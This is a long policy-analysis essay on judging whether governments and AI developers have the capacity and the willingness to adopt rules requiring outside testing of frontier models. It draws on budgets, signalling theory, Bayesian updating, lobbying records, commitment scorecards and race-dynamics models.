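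The British institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and plans for £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to its parent department, DSIT (2025). At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million. That month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, which would come to £40 million a year if spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff.

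The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, just short of its goal of 140. That figure overstates its ability to supervise frontier developers, because the staff are spread across six units, including one for "AI for Societal Good". The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that tests frontier models, employs 30 people who mainly study the risks from AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Office has enough staff to cover the whole range of such risks. The comparison is only suggestive, because METR and a regulator do different jobs.

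No public body can match what developers can spend. The Treasury is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is about $268 million, or more than 25 years of CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year. The companies set the price of their own credits, so the real cost to them is probably lower. The gap in pay is easier to compare. Gardhouse and colleagues collected these figures for annual base pay in technical roles:

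| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---:|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, roles such as research engineer | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices, senior experts | $241,000–422,000 |

Some company salaries exceed $724,000, and none of these figures include shares. The British institute pays more than the AI Office even though both are public bodies, so part of the EU's problem comes from its own pay scales and hiring rules. The EU could fix that part without matching OpenAI's pay.

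How much money an actor needs depends on the change it seeks. Testing a few models by agreement with their developers takes a small expert team. A regulator that blocks a release may have to defend its decision in court against a company with far more lawyers and engineers, so it needs people who can document the tests and explain them to a judge.

### When the companies hold the knowledge

Technical knowledge is the hardest kind of capacity for governments to acquire, because much of it exists only inside the companies they want to regulate. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) contrasts AI with cars and medical devices, which regulators can buy, take apart and test using public science. Outside researchers cannot reproduce the largest AI models, and trade secrecy hides how developers build them. Hadfield writes that the only people who might know the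 answers to some questions about the risks are "bound to secrecy within AI technology companies".

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way to use the companies' knowledge without letting them decide the rules. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They would therefore begin with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how each developer follows them, and urgently build up the regulator's own expertise. Under this plan, a regulator needs to know enough to spot a bad safety case, which takes less expertise than inventing every safety test itself.

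A government can gain some of the remaining knowledge through access to developers' models. The British institute has agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, which is much better evidence of its knowledge than its budget is. But companies can withdraw from these agreements, so knowledge that depends on them could become outdated when relations worsen.

Hadfield's alternative is compulsory registration. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large each frontier model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. They would face penalties for false or incomplete reports but would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply too. Registration could not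 reveal a danger that the developer had missed, but it would let officials compare all the developers, which no single company can do. If one developer reported a new danger, officials could ask whether the others had looked for it.

Hiring people who have built or tested frontier models is the most direct remedy. It also makes the other two more useful, because an agency needs staff who understand what the companies disclose. An assessor can check how many technical posts an agency has filled, how long its experts stay, and whether it has the computing power to run its own tests. Gardhouse and colleagues found the AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power unclear. An agency that has to borrow all its computers and models from developers will find it hard to run tests the developers oppose.

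### How capacity gets overestimated

An actor can have formal power without being able to use it. If Congress made CAISSI the national tester, CAISSI would have the legal authority at once but would still lack much of what it needs to do the job. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST was filling in. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research on AI safety. Some observers hope that closer ties with the White House will bring it more money, but the White House science office, which Kratsios runs, has little to spare from its $8.0 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

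Another common error is to assume that an actor who can block a rule can also deliver one. Forty-one senators acting together can almost certainly stop a testing law, but they cannot pass one. A court can strike the law down but cannot set up a testing office. A forecaster should therefore estimate an actor's chance of delivering the rule separately from its chance of stopping it. Once a rule is adopted, enforcing it also takes more than the power to stop a model. Hadfield suggests that officials could suspend a model's registration as an "off-switch", which would halt its use quickly, but this would be of little help without people who could tell when to suspend a model and when it was safe to turn it back on.

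Ignoring the deadline also inflates estimates of capacity, because many actors could eventually do what they cannot do in time. In June 2026, Congress had not settled NIST's 2027 budget, and the 2028 request was still to come. If CAISI asked for a new testing team in that request, it would have at most three months to hire the team before the end of 2027, because the 2028 fiscal year begins in October 2027. Special funding could arrive sooner, but it would need its own vote. Large laws take longer still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and legislators have since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

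Changing a law after it passes is also slow. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the prevailing view that countries with more veto players can commit to a policy more firmly but adapt it less easily. A statute that listed specific tests for AI models would probably be out of date long before the House, the Senate and the president agreed to amend it. Its drafters could avoid much of that problem by letting the regulator update the tests.

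## Judging willingness: words, costs and past conduct

Willingness is harder to observe than capacity. Anyone can look up an agency's budget, but no public record shows how hard a party leader will push for a bill next year. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) accepts that it is often impossible to know what a decision maker really intends, and recommends looking at indirect signs instead, such as the resources the person has committed and the pressure that supporters can apply.

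Signs of willingness need to concern the same change for which the assessor estimated capacity. A senator who speaks warmly about AI safety may still oppose a law that lets a regulator block a release. It also helps to ask how difficult it would be for an unwilling actor to send the same signal without doing what it stands for, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls "fakeability".

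### Seven kinds of evidence

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it shows | How an unwilling actor can fake it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statements | The position the actor wants people to associate with it | Praise regulation without naming a rule | Speeches, company blogs, hearing transcripts |
| Interviews and surveys | The reasons for a position and the conditions attached to it | Give the answer the interviewer wants | Research papers, polls, candidate questionnaires |
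| Position on a named bill text | Which duties the actor would accept | Back a bill that has no chance, or request amendments that gut it | Letters to committees, recorded votes |
| Lobbying records | What the actor asks for when few people are watching | Leave the work to a trade association | Lobbying registers, freedom-of-information requests |
| Money spent | How much the actor will give up for the cause | Fund both sides, or give sums it will not miss | Election-finance filings, budgets, annual reports |
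| Kept or broken commitments | What the actor does once a promise becomes inconvenient | Promise something vague, or something it already does | Progress reports, independent scorecards |
| Steps that are hard to reverse | That the actor has limited its own later choices | Leave an exit in the small print | Statutes, contracts, company charters |

This order is only a starting point. A legislator who defends a specific bill in front of hostile voters gives better evidence of willingness than a billionaire who donates $1,000 to the bill's supporters. Spending records can also be hard to interpret. US federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and the total it spent, but the company does not have to state which side it took. A donation to a candidate may have nothing to do with the candidate's views on AI.

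### Why costs make evidence more credible

The ranking relies on an idea from economics. An employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be can still observe how much education they have. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that education can reveal productivity even if it does nothing to increase it, as long as more productive people need less money, time or effort to acquire it.

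In his example, unproductive workers are worth 1 to the employer and productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs an unproductive worker y but a productive worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold y*, and 1 to everyone else. Education then separates the two groups if both of these conditions hold:

- Unproductive workers do better without it: 1 > 2 − y*, so y* > 1.
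- Productive workers do better with it: 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* < 2.

If the threshold is below 1, everyone gets the education and the employer learns nothing. If it is above 2, nobody does.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that invites outside assessors to examine its models. Suppose a company that intends to comply with an assessment rule has already organised its safety records, so an assessment takes it half as much work as it would take a company with no such intention. If the assessment is a one-day visit, both companies will invite assessors for the good publicity. If it is so intrusive that it would halt all other work, neither will. Outsiders can tell the two companies apart only if the assessment is demanding enough to deter the second company but not the first.

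A costly signal is an act that an unwilling actor would find too expensive to imitate. Its opposite is cheap talk, a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it proves false. Spence's example also shows that a high price is not enough to make an act a signal. If a $10 million safety conference costs willing and unwilling companies the same and improves their reputations equally, both kinds will hold conferences.

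*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders send to other countries. Leaders can sink costs by paying in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a promise in front of voters who would be angry if it were broken. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who was trying to explain how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for its interests around the world.

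A developer sinks costs when it builds secure rooms for outside testers. It ties its hands when it signs a contract with a large penalty for turning the testers away. Tying hands fits Spence's condition well, because a company that keeps its word never pays the penalty. Secure rooms cost the company money whatever its intentions, so building them is informative only if a willing company has more to gain from them than an unwilling one.

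In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, and they never bluff with either kind of signal. He recognised that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not apply to every real case. A costly signal should therefore raise an assessor's estimate of an actor's willingness, but it does not prove that the actor is willing.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the actor bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the actor does later. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of signal. The examples below come from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, which applied Quek's scheme to AI.

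| | Cost does not depend on later conduct | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs: building facilities to test AI | Reducible costs: investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |
| Paid later | Instalment costs: continuing verification of AI systems | Tied hands: a public commitment to test models |

Reducible costs are costs that the actor can recover by keeping its promise. Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments and found that each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. However, he measured how credible people found the signals, and they can be wrong about who is sincere.

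### How far should each piece of evidence move the estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine weak and strong evidence. Let W mean that a developer will make a sustained attempt to get an assessment law passed, so that P(W) is its willingness. Then:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | W) / P(evidence | not W)

The odds assigned before any signal should be based on facts that the developer did not arrange to impress anyone. Spence uses the term "index" for a characteristic that a person cannot change, such as age. An actor's incentives are often nearly as hard to change, at least in the short run. Post and colleagues think that who a decision maker's key constituents are, what they want and how much leverage they have can be a more reliable guide than the decision maker's own statements.

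Suppose the developer's incentives and the record of similar companies suggest odds of 1:3 that it is willing, or a willingness of 0.25. Its chief executive then gives a speech in favour of AI regulation. If 90 per cent of willing developers would give such a speech, and 75 per cent of unwilling ones would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2. Later the company publicly supports a bill that would bind it. If 40 per cent of willing developers would do that but only 10 per cent of unwilling ones, the ratio is 4.

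| Evidence so far | Calculation | Odds | Willingness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 1:3 | 0.25 |
| Speech | 1/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 | 2:5 | 0.29 |
| Speech and support for the bill | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 8:5 | 0.62 |

The speech hardly changes the estimate, because most unwilling developers would have given it too. The support for the bill more than doubles the estimate. Both ratios are judgements. If the ratio for the bill were 2, the final figure would be 0.44, and if it were 8, the figure would be 0.76.

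Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the developer is willing. Suppose the chief executive gives the same speech in ten cities. Counting each speech separately would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise the probability that the developer is willing from 0.25 to 0.67. Ten copies of one speech would count for more than a speech plus support for a binding bill. A chief executive who has given the speech once will probably give it again, whether sincere or not, so the ratio for each repeat should be close to 1.

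Correlation can be harder to spot. A company that supports a bill may also publish an article about it, sign a joint letter and send a witness to the hearing. All four actions may follow from one decision. If the assessor gave the article its own ratio of 4, willingness would rise from 0.62 to 0.86. The ratio should instead reflect how much more likely the article is from a willing company than from an unwilling one, given that both have already endorsed the bill. If that ratio is 1.1, the estimate rises only to 0.64. Assessors can guard against double counting by grouping the evidence by the decision that produced it and assigning each group a single ratio.

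### What a signature can hide

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. The people who signed it may have been willing to work for a pause, but signing alone doesn't show that they were.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received contributions from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not think it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he disagreed with "almost every line". Many signed to get the attention of regulators or the public.

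The signatures were therefore weak evidence for someone planning a campaign for a pause. They were better evidence of support for some kind of regulation, since none of the signatories in the study thought AI could be left entirely to the free market. But the signatories disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Some wanted to treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons, while one did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

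In the interviews, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said he thought a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to pause too. If he was right, some of them may have had conditional willingness, a readiness to act only if something else happens. A signature does not show such a condition, but an assessor can ask about it directly, for example whether a company would accept a delay if its rivals had to accept the same one.

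Interviews also have weaknesses. About three-quarters of the people whom Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and the study left out everyone who had refused to sign. The signatories were interviewed after the letter had become famous for starting a debate rather than a pause, which may have affected how they remembered their motives. Even sincere answers about what people think don't show how much work they will do.

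### Public words and private requests

An actor's position on a specific bill is more useful evidence of willingness than general support for regulation, because a bill specifies who must do what. Even then, the amendments the actor asks for matter. OpenAI's early dealings with the European Union show how much private documents can add to the public record.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals and spoke repeatedly of the need for global regulation. That June, Perrigo (2023), a journalist at TIME, reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* what the company had been asking European officials for. The report was based on documents Perrigo had obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information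 requests.

At a meeting in June 2022, OpenAI's staff told officials they were worried that the planned AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, the company sent the officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It also asked them to drop an amendment that would have covered AI systems whose text or images could pass for human work. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said OpenAI had got what it asked for.

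These documents are better evidence than the speeches because OpenAI wrote them to influence particular clauses and had less reason to expect the public to read them. They show that Altman's general support for regulation was a poor guide to what the company wanted from a law covering its own products.

They do not prove that he lied to Congress. OpenAI sent its paper about eight months before his testimony, and its views could have changed. A company can also want licences for very powerful systems and lighter duties for GPT-3 without contradicting itself. Not every request was for weaker safety rules, since OpenAI also wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment. The company told Perrigo that it wrote the paper at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

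We also can't tell how much OpenAI's lobbying achieved, because Microsoft and Google had been arguing for a lighter burden too. The requests are still evidence of what OpenAI wanted, whether or not they worked. But they are now four years old, so they are weak evidence of what the company wants in 2026.

### Do AI companies keep their promises?

An actor's record on past promises shows what it does after the publicity has faded. In 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and sharing information about risks. The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

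In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company received 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently assigned every score, using information up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

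The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off, while the other companies had signed at least 15 months before it. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45.

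Results varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---:|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and met the indicators by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share private information with the government |
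| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The two figures for model weights come from an inconsistency in the paper. Its text counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17 per cent, but its table of scores lists Palantir at 100 per cent, which raises the average to 23 per cent. Either way, most companies had published nothing that satisfied the researchers.

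Some of these scores are much better evidence of willingness than others. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. An unwilling company would do the same, so this reporting is almost no evidence of willingness. Giving a government office access to a model before release has less commercial appeal, and only two companies had agreed to do it.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published about themselves, and just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might, for example, protect its model weights very well without publishing how. A score of 1 can also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child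 sexual exploitation.

The scores also mix willingness with capacity. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the rest. The six include some of the world's largest companies, which have more staff to write safety documents, and the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. And the study could not show what the companies would have done without the promises.

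An earlier check reached similar conclusions. Wang and colleagues recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on testing and on labelling AI-generated content, but less on sharing information. The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to become inadequate as transparency becomes more expensive for the companies. That is a forecast, but it points to a general problem with records of kept promises, which don't show that a company would keep a promise if doing so became more expensive.

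Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal, fit the company's business and define what evidence would show success. Such commitments would also make willingness easier to judge, because a company could not meet them just by describing what it already does.

### Steps that are hard to reverse

In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model's skill at cyberattacks made a broad release irresponsible. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first.

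Withholding a model from most customers costs money, so Anthropic's decision to do so was better evidence of willingness than a speech about responsibility. It showed that the company would restrain itself over one model, but not that it would campaign for a law that lets a regulator make such decisions. Anthropic could also easily reverse the decision.

Reversibility matters because both incentives and intentions change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two problems with costly signals. The power shift problem is that the gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed the losses. The type shift problem is that the people in charge may be replaced, or may come to want different things as they gain power.

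Both problems also arise with companies. Suppose a developer signs a contract to pay $50 million if it ever releases a model without an outside assessment. The penalty is a strong incentive to wait for the assessment when releasing early would earn $20 million, but a weak one if releasing the next model early could earn $500 million. A new chief executive might also care less about the promise than the one who signed it.

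Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible to go back on the commitment. A developer, for example, could give an independent trustee the legal power to stop a release, on terms that the company cannot change alone. For a government, the closest equivalent is usually a statute, which Congress can repeal only with the same consents it needed to pass it. The assessor should read the exit clauses of any such arrangement before giving it much weight.

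### From one willing actor to political will

Passing a law usually takes many willing people. Post and colleagues define political will as "the extent of committed support among key decision makers" for a particular solution to a particular problem. Their definition has four parts, which become four questions about a law that would require testing before release:

1. **Do enough decision makers intend to support it?** The list should include the veto players and everyone who must carry out or enforce the law.
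2. **Do they agree on the problem, and is it on the formal agenda?** Legislators who worry about cyberattacks and legislators who worry about lost jobs may both call for "action on AI" and want different laws. Signs of agreement include similar language from different factions and a hearing on the specific risk.
3. **Are they committed?** The evidence in the ranking above belongs here, along with the rewards and punishments each person faces.
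4. **Do they support the same solution, and could it work?** A law without money, staff or penalties suggests that some of its supporters don't mind if it fails.

Whose support is enough to pass a law can change quickly. During the debate over US health-care reform, the Democrats lost a special election in Massachusetts, and with it the Senate seat they needed to end a filibuster. They had to finish the reform by a different procedure, for which a different set of supporters was enough.

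The fourth question helps detect what Post and colleagues call "false" political will. Politicians can appear committed by studying a problem endlessly, firing an official as a scapegoat, or passing a law and then severely underfunding it. Governments often set up anticorruption bodies, for example, without enough money or power to fight corruption. Post and colleagues count capacity as part of political will, so an assessor who estimates the two separately has to avoid penalising an actor twice for the same lack of capacity.

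Actors can sometimes commit themselves through procedure. In the 1980s the United States had more military bases than it needed, but members of Congress protected the bases in their own areas. Congress created a bipartisan commission to draw up a list of closures, which the president and Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. By agreeing to this rule in advance, members gave up the chance to remove individual bases from the list. Congress could then close many bases at once, when it would probably have failed to close them one by one.

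Raile later helped turn the framework into a toolkit with four tasks: identify the stakeholders, find out how they see the problem and the solutions, bring those views closer together, and build firm commitments. This makes the four questions useful to campaigners as well as forecasters. For example, if legislators already agree on the problem but not the solution, another report about the dangers of AI will probably achieve less than a meeting about the text of the bill.

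### When every good deed looks like strategy

Observers can also be too suspicious. Some critics explain a company's support for regulation as public relations and its opposition as greed. They say the company is trying to win goodwill when it keeps a promise and showing its true character when it breaks one. On this view, nothing the company does could count as evidence of willingness.

Bayes' rule shows why this is wrong. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of willing developers and 10 per cent of unwilling ones would support the bill, so 60 per cent of willing developers and 90 per cent of unwilling ones would not. Failure to support it therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. That would lower the probability that the developer is willing from 0.29, its value after the speech, to 0.21.

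Suppose a critic argues that unwilling developers are just as likely as willing ones to support the bill, because doing so is good strategy. Each group then has a 40 per cent chance of supporting it and a 60 per cent chance of not supporting it, so support and lack of support both have a ratio of 1. A critic who dismisses the company's support as meaningless for this reason therefore cannot hold a lack of support against it.

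An actor can be willing for selfish reasons. A developer might push hard for a rule requiring outside assessment because it fears lawsuits, or because the rule would burden its rivals more. Such motives still matter because they affect which version of the rule the company will support and for how long.

Observers often make the mistake of blaming a government's every failure to act on a lack of political will. *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a note for practitioners on the British government's website, advises them to look at the constraints and trade-offs from the official's side. An official who wants an assessment rule may wait because an attempt this year would fail. The delay lowers the chance of an attempt this year, but it is weak evidence about what the official would do after an election.

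An assessor can guard against both too much trust and too much suspicion by deciding in advance what would count as evidence of willingness. Before the developer takes a position on the bill, the assessor writes down that support would raise its willingness from 0.29 to 0.62, and that anything else would lower it to 0.21. If the company then supports the bill, the assessor can still argue that the ratio of 4 was too high, but has to explain what has changed since the estimate was written down.

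## Actors that also create the risk

The actors with the most capacity to make AI safer are often the ones making it dangerous, because reducing the risk and creating it take the same resources. A frontier developer has the models, the computing power and the engineers who understand the models. With these it can test a model more thoroughly than any outsider, or release one that nobody knows how to control. A national government can block that release by law, but it may also want the model for its armed forces.

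These actors should not be ruled out, because outside assessment needs the developers' cooperation and a binding rule needs a government. They know the danger best, but that is not enough reason to trust them, since they may still be unwilling to give up money or power. Judging an actor's willingness means working out what it would gain or lose under each version of a rule.

### Why a company may want a rule it would not follow alone

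Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful with a new model or rush it out. In each cell, A's payoff comes first. The payoffs include everything the companies' leaders care about, safety as well as profit.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. If B is careful, rushing gives A 4 instead of 3, and if B rushes, it gives A 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both rush and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

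A penalty f for rushing reverses the result if 4 − f < 3 and 2 − f < 1, both of which require f > 1. If the regulator catches a rushing company with probability q, the fine F must satisfy qF > 1, so a regulator that catches one case in four must fine more than 4. With a large enough penalty, both companies are careful, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 2. Each would therefore accept up to 1 in inspection costs to have the rule.

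Neither would follow the rule alone, as A's payoffs show:

| Whom the rule binds | What happens | A's payoff |
|---|---|---:|
| Only B | A rushes, B is careful | 4 |
| Both | Both are careful | 3 |
| Nobody | Both rush | 2 |
| Only A | A is careful, B rushes | 1 |

A company can therefore sincerely call for regulation while it keeps rushing. It prefers a rule that binds both companies to no rule, but slowing down alone would lower its payoff by 1 and would not slow its rival. However, it would prefer a rule that bound only its rival.

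Companies that face this choice repeatedly might manage without a regulator. Suppose each company values the next round at a fraction w of the current one, and will rush forever once the other cheats. Keeping an agreement to be careful is worth 3/(1 − w), and cheating is worth 4 + 2w/(1 − w), so the agreement can hold if w is at least ½. This only works if each company can see the other cheat and both expect the competition to continue. A company that thinks its next model could decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

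Some leaders may dislike the danger so much that rushing past a careful rival is worth only 2.5 to them. If the other payoffs stay the same, their company will be careful when it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above ⅔. Good evidence that the rival will be careful may be enough to make this company careful too, whereas a company with the original payoffs would rush even if it trusted its rival. Both have conditional willingness, but only the second needs an enforceable rule.

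*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a more detailed race in which developers who skip precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Suppose a large prize is close and skipping precautions makes development v times as fast. If the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), developers end up rushing, although they would do better if all were careful. If rushing is 50 per cent faster, that range is 33 to 78 per cent. Developers are careful without a rule when the risk is higher than this. At lower risks, the model treats rushing as better for everyone, but it counts only the developers' own losses. Including harm to other people would make care worthwhile at some of these lower risks too.

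### Governments have similar motives

Governments also compete with each other, and a rule that slows a country's own developers can seem to help a rival state. They compete partly for military advantage, since a model that finds flaws in computer networks is useful for both attack and defence, and partly for economic growth. According to Wu (2025), states now treat AI as a "national security imperative" and compete for the markets, capital and resources needed to develop it.

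These goals can lead governments to favour particular companies. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race with China ties economic goals to security goals, and so wins American AI companies backing from their own government and perhaps from others. A government that depends on a few companies for weapons, growth and prestige will find it harder to punish them.

A government therefore sets the penalty for its own companies while competing with other governments, and may choose one too small to change the companies' behaviour. The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power, because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split it up in 1974. CAISI's focus areas raise the same concern because they include both security and the adoption of American AI.

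Rivalry between states is harder to regulate than rivalry between companies because no higher authority can fine states, so they have to monitor and penalise one another. But security concerns can also motivate a government to regulate. A government that fears attacks on its power grid has reason to want dangerous models tested, whatever its rivals do.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

A capable actor may also support a rule that is too weak or that binds the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose model (the generalist) and another that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening (the specialist). They act in this order:

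1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level β₀, at a cost of β₀².
4. The specialist raises safety to a final level β₁, at a cost of (β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns β₁, which they share as agreed.

Either company can withdraw, leaving both with nothing. These costs and revenues come from the paper's simplest example, in which customers pay more for a safer product.

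Without a rule, and with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 to safety. The final level is 0.5, and each earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can spend nothing on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49. If the split stays equal, the generalist's payoff rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to 0.0049, which is still better than withdrawing.

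The fall can be larger if the companies split the revenue equally. In that case, the paper's formulas imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut it by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this kind of game, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist will reduce safety.

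The table shows what happens when the companies bargain over the split as well:

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The stronger rule on both companies doubles safety and makes both better off. They could not get the same result by promising it to each other. Once the generalist had built the model to 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, which would give it 0.3125 and leave the generalist with 0.125. The generalist would foresee this and invest less. Regulation works here as a commitment device because it binds both companies. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

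But the generalist earns most from the weak rule on its customer. A frontier developer that asks lawmakers to "regulate uses, not models" may be asking for that rule. The model has only one generalist and leaves out harm to the public, so we can't use it to estimate how often weak rules backfire in practice. It does show that an assessor needs to check which company a rule binds and how strictly.

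### Does the supporter want safety or weaker rivals?

Companies may also support regulation because it hurts their competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose every developer has to pay $20 million a year for audits. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on audits, but a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If the start-up closed and its customers brought the large company $30 million in extra profit, the large company would be $10 million ahead, even if the audits found nothing.

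Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. AI regulators are vulnerable to capture because AI companies hold much of the knowledge regulators need. Industry funding could add to the problem. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test frontier models. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that Hassabis thinks the industry would probably have to fund this body so that it could afford top experts and enough computing power. He may be right about the cost, but the testers would then depend on money from the companies they test.

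Three tests help to separate a supporter that wants a common rule from one that wants to burden its rivals:

| Test | Supporter that wants a common rule | Supporter that wants to burden rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind its supporter most? | Accepts duties on its own most capable models | Prefers duties that fall on smaller firms, customers or foreign companies |
| Does the supporter accept outside enforcement? | Wants inspectors and penalties, since rivals could otherwise cheat | Prefers self-certification or a body it can influence |
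| Does it still agree once amendments hurt it? | Stays while the rule still restrains everyone | Leaves when its advantage disappears |

The burden of a regulation depends on its cost relative to what a company can afford, so a large developer might pay the most in dollars and still be burdened least. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to large frontier developers, so the Act would not help them much in crushing start-ups, though one large developer could still hope to use it to slow another.

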